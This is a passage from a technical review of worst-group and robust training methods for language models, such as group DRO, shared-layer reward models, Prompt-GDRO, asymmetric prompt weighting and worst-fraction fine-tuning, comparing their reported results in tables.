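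Suppose the log has 9,000 records from A and 1,000 from B, and each group's error is proportional to one over the square root of its number of records. The errors are then proportional to 0.011 for A and 0.032 for B. Weighted by the groups' shares of the log, they average 0.013. Moving all the weight to B raises the average to 0.032, which is two and a half times as large. So worst-group training relies most on the least accurate estimates. Mandal recommends collecting more records from the small groups or, if that isn't possible, improving the estimates for them.

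Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, measured this problem in language models. They started from max-min training, which fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons and then trains the policy to raise the lowest group's estimated reward. In one experiment, the model completed film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive tone and somewhat about brevity. In the other, the model solved school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correctness 20% of the weight, but the majority gave the rest to brevity and the minority gave it to detailed explanation.

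Their remedy is a reward model with a shared layer, which learns from everyone's comparisons, and a small separate part for each group. These are the minority's average scores:

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate reward models | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, separate reward models | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
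| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A max-min policy trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. The policies trained on estimated rewards had the same objective, so their shortfall comes mostly from errors in those estimates. For reviews with separate reward models, the shortfall is 0.135 when the minority supplies 20% of the data and 0.218 when it supplies 1%. Weighting can't remove it, because the policy is already training for the group with the lowest estimated reward.

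On reviews, the shared layer helped whatever the group's share of the data. In theory, a separate reward model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from its own group, while the shared model's error shrinks with the square root of the number from all groups. For a group with 1% of the data, that is a tenfold difference.

On mathematics, the shared layer helped when the minority was small but did worse at 15% and 20%. The preferred styles in the two groups are nearly opposite, so once the minority has enough data, the majority's comparisons may hurt more than they help. The scores also don't rise steadily with the minority's share. With separate models, the minority did worst at 5%, not at 1%, which suggests that chance in fitting the reward models matters a good deal.

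These groups are also groups of people, and here the policy can't tell which group it is answering. If the groups were defined by prompt, the policy could serve both, but it would still depend on a reward model trained on few comparisons from the smaller group.

### Groups that can't improve

A group may also have a high loss because its prompts are impossible or its rewards are wrong. Suppose one group's comparisons have random labels. No model can then average a DPO loss below log 2, or 0.69, on new comparisons from that group. If the other groups reach a loss of 0.19, the difference of 0.5 never closes. With a step size of 0.01, a randomly labelled group that starts with 1% of the weight has half of it after about 920 updates and 99% after about 1,840, by which point the model is training almost entirely on noise.

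Reweighting individual examples carries the same risk. The method in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) needs no group labels because it reweights the examples within each batch, the data for one training step. It chooses the weights that maximize the batch's loss, within a limit on how much weight may move. If a batch has 100 examples and 10% of the weight may move, the worst-case choice removes the ten examples with the lowest loss and gives all their weight to the one with the highest. That example then counts eleven times as much as usual, so if its label is wrong, a large part of the update is wrong too.

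Even so, the robust reward models were more accurate on average, and markedly so on reasoning. The experiments used models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, trained on one preference dataset and tested on others. Perhaps wrong labels were rare enough, or the test data different enough from the training data, that the method's benefit outweighed the harm they caused.

A cap on the weights limits the damage from a noisy group. Guo and colleagues capped the weights in the pharmacy study, and Mandal's method keeps the group weights within a chosen distance of the observed shares. Ramesh and colleagues suggest optimising a mixture of the worst-group loss and the average. But all three approaches also limit how much they can help a neglected group, and the developer can't tell from a high loss whether a group is noisy or neglected. One check is to train a model on that group alone, because more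 weight won't help if the loss stays high even then.

### Groups that follow the model's current difficulty

Developers don't always know which groups matter. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* groups prompts during online training by how hard each one is for the current model. Its method, Prompt-GDRO, estimates how often at least one of eight responses to a prompt is correct. It sorts prompts by this rate into bins ten percentage points wide and moves a prompt to another bin only when its estimated rate has clearly crossed the boundary.

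Each bin's score is a running average of its loss per prompt, so a bin doesn't get a high score just for having many prompts. The method multiplies the GRPO updates in each bin by e^(a constant × the bin's score), with limits on both the score and the multiplier.

The experiments trained three Qwen3 models on about 14,000 mathematics prompts. A second method, Rollout-GDRO, left the weights alone and moved sampled responses from easy bins to harder ones, keeping the average at four per prompt. The table gives accuracy in a single attempt, averaged over six sets of test scores, and the share of problems solved within eight attempts:

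| Model size | Measure | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO (more weight) | Rollout-GDRO (more samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | One attempt | 25.8% | 29.7% | 30.0% |
| | Eight attempts | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | One attempt | 38.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| | Eight attempts | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | One attempt | 43.6% | 46.9% | 46.1% |
| | Eight attempts | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

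These figures come from each run's best checkpoint, which favours runs whose scores fluctuate, but the gains are large and consistent. In a smaller test on MATH, accuracy on the worst-off group was 33.9% with GRPO and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. A version that grouped prompts by class reached 37.7%, but its weight became concentrated on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread its weight over about 24.

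The average improved along with the worst group, presumably because much of plain GRPO's training goes to prompts that the model has already mastered. Extra samples helped as much as extra weight, which suggests that hard prompts had too few useful responses as well as too little influence on training.

Later in training, however, the weights shifted towards prompts with a 60% to 90% chance of at least one correct answer in eight responses, rather than simply following the failure rate. For a prompt with a steady success rate, that means 11% to 25% per response, so these prompts were hard but solvable.

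The choice of loss may explain this. Prompt-GDRO uses GRPO's training loss plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. GRPO's standardised rewards average zero in every response set, however often the model fails, so the GRPO part of the loss is also zero for freshly sampled responses. Only the penalty and any further updates on the same responses can then make the total loss differ from zero. Extra weight also could not have helped a prompt whose responses had all failed, because GRPO produces no update for the weight to multiply.

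Grouping prompts by difficulty also does not guarantee good performance on any particular language or topic. If Yoruba prompts are spread across the bins, the method could improve performance in every bin while Yoruba prompts still lag within each one.

### Weighting each prompt by its success rate

A developer can also skip groups and set each prompt's weight directly from its success rate. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compared six such weightings in online training. Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, learned an arithmetic puzzle and multiplication from a starting accuracy of about 2.5%, with sixteen responses to each prompt. The table, where p is a prompt's success rate, shows the weight each method gives the update when 1, 8 or 15 of the sixteen responses are correct, and the accuracy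 the model eventually reached with that method.

| Weighting | 1 correct | 8 correct | 15 correct | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, p(1 − p) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | about 74% |
| GRPO, √(p(1 − p)) | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 74% |
| Uniform, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 74% |
| Plateau, 0.5 up to p = 0.5, then as GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 80% |
| Square root, √(1 − p) | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.25 | about 80% |
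| Linear, 1 − p | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | about 80% |

The three asymmetric weightings, which favour hard prompts over easy ones, did best. Uniform weighting gives both hard and easy prompts four times as much weight as GRPO does, and it did no better than GRPO. The improvement came from shifting weight from easy prompts to hard ones, which F-GRPO also does. All six methods performed similarly up to about 74%. After that, many hard prompts remained, and only the asymmetric weightings kept improving. Three separate runs with linear weighting gave similar results.

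The advantage disappeared when supervised training had already made the model competent. On MATH, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 38% to between 53% and 56% under every weighting. By then almost no prompts had a low but non-zero success rate, so the extra weight applied to very few of them. An experiment with a second competent model also showed no difference.

Heckel and colleagues analyse the trade-off with a model of how the success rate p grows, in which every weighting has the same total budget. GRPO's weighting needs the fewest updates to reach a success rate of 100%. But successes are scarce when p is low, and if each unit of training therefore requires 1/p samples, the square-root weighting needs the fewest samples. Their formulas imply that the square-root weighting needs 11% more updates than GRPO's when p starts at 10%, and that GRPO's needs a third more samples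 than the square-root weighting when p starts at 3%.

Unlike GRPO, the asymmetric weightings learn from sets in which every response failed. They make those responses less likely, which makes other responses more likely, including any correct ones. When Heckel and colleagues removed the all-failure sets from plateau weighting, training became less stable and final accuracy fell. A lower learning rate restored stability but not accuracy, though the result was still better than GRPO's.

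It isn't obvious why sets containing only failures matter so much. In the two-outcome example with linear weighting, sixteen responses per set and a 2% success rate, they make up 72% of sets but supply only about 5% of the average push towards success. A language model can be wrong in many ways, so the larger benefit may be that discouraging a common wrong answer leads the model to try others.

In another experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters started with a 1.3% success rate on GSM8K. If every prompt had that success rate, 81% of sets would contain only failures. These all-failure sets dominated the gradient, so the researchers ignored them for the first 50 or 100 steps under linear and plateau weighting. Plateau weighting then finished slightly ahead of GRPO. Linear and plateau weighting, like group DRO, never stop giving weight to an impossible prompt, because it fails every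 time.

Learning only from successes did much worse on the arithmetic task. Heckel and colleagues kept the linear weighting's emphasis on hard prompts but ignored failures, and final accuracy was lower than with every other method, including GRPO. Reward-weighted fine-tuning with rewards of 0 and 1 also ignores failures, although this experiment was online.

### Training on the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes. If α = 10%, a policy's conditional value at risk is the mean reward of its lowest-scoring tenth of outcomes. This has the same structure as group DRO with a cap, because it equals the lowest average that reweighting the outcomes can produce if no outcome may count more than 1/α times its usual amount.

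Training on the worst fraction of responses moves training towards hard prompts only if that fraction comes from the whole batch rather than from each prompt's responses. Suppose a model gives ten responses to each of two prompts. On the easy prompt, nine responses earn 0.9 and one earns 0.1. On the hard prompt, all ten earn 0.3. Taking the worst half of each prompt's responses selects five from each, so both prompts keep the same weight. Taking the worst half of the batch selects nine responses to the hard prompt and one to the easy prompt, so the hard prompt gets more weight.

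*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains on the lowest-scoring fraction of each batch. GPT-2 and GPT-J had to continue film reviews positively or online comments without toxicity, including when the opening was hostile. In the basic form of this training, every response in the lowest-scoring fraction scores at or below the cut-off, so the model learns only what to avoid. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore started with a model that supervised training had already taught to write positive text, used whole batches at first, and then gradually narrowed training to the lowest-scoring responses. With GPT-2, this method beat ordinary reward training on average, and its advantage was greatest on the most negative and toxic openings.

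*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines the worst fraction separately for each prompt. For comparison, Liu, Wu and colleagues trained small models with Chaudhary and colleagues' method, using different fractions. The table compares models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. Higher scores are better. The average over the worst 80% is fairly close to an ordinary average.

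| Task | Worst 20%: trained on 10% | Worst 20%: trained on 90% | Worst 80%: trained on 10% | Worst 80%: trained on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive film reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst outcomes on all three tasks. The broader average fell only for film reviews, by 0.10, which could easily be chance because scores on that task varied by about 0.25 between runs. Liu, Wu and colleagues' model takes the fraction as an input, so a user can choose it when asking for a response. It matched or slightly beat the better of the other two models in all six comparisons.

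The tasks in both papers have graded scores. With pass-or-fail rewards, training on the worst tenth of responses to each prompt would provide no training signal for hard prompts. If a prompt's success rate is below 90%, its worst tenth are all failures, so their average reward stays at zero even if the success rate rises from 2% to 50%. Only prompts with success rates above 90% have any gradient. Similarly, if the worst tenth is taken across a whole batch, there is no gradient when more than a tenth of the batch's responses fail.

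### Which methods can use a fixed log

A dash in this table means that the main results don't include the figure.

| Method | Needs group labels | Data | Change for the worst-off group | Change in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal group weights | Yes | Fixed log | Smaller gain than with group DRO, and none if sizes are equal | – |
| Group DRO (Ramesh and colleagues) | Yes | Fixed log | Lower loss, higher accuracy | – |
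| Max-min with a shared layer (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz) | Yes | Stored comparisons, then fresh responses | Between −0.04 and +0.15, compared with separate reward models | – |
| Reweighting within a batch (Mandal and colleagues) | No | Stored comparisons for DPO and the reward model, fresh responses for training a policy on its scores | – | Higher reward-model accuracy on unfamiliar data |
| Prompt-GDRO | No | Fresh responses | +5.7 points on MATH | +3.3 to +5.5 points |
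| Asymmetric weights (Heckel and colleagues) | No | Fresh responses | – | +6 points from a weak start, none after supervised training |
| Worst fraction of a batch (Chaudhary and colleagues) | No | Fresh responses | Largest gains on the riskiest prompts | Higher |

The methods that need fresh responses adjust to what the current policy gets wrong. A developer could compute success rates or the worst fraction once from a log, but the resulting weights would go out of date as the model improved. Updating them from the log would require propensity weights, which are noisy.

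Group DRO can keep adjusting its weights on a fixed log because it can recompute the loss on stored records at any time. The developer has to choose the loss carefully, because the one used in reward-weighted fine-tuning can move weight to the easier group. This loss is minus the reward times the log-probability of the response. Suppose 80% of A's responses and 20% of B's earned a reward of 1, the rest earned 0, and the rewarded responses in both groups have an average log-probability of −50. The average loss is then 40 for A and 10 for B, so group DRO would move weight to A. A group with no recorded successes would have a loss of zero and lose its weight altogether.

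Dividing each group's loss by its mean reward corrects this for groups with some successes, and both losses in the example become 50. The normalized losses still depend on response length, so a group with long answers would appear to be doing badly. A better measure is the difference between the current loss and the lowest loss that training on the group alone can reach, though this requires an extra training run for each group.
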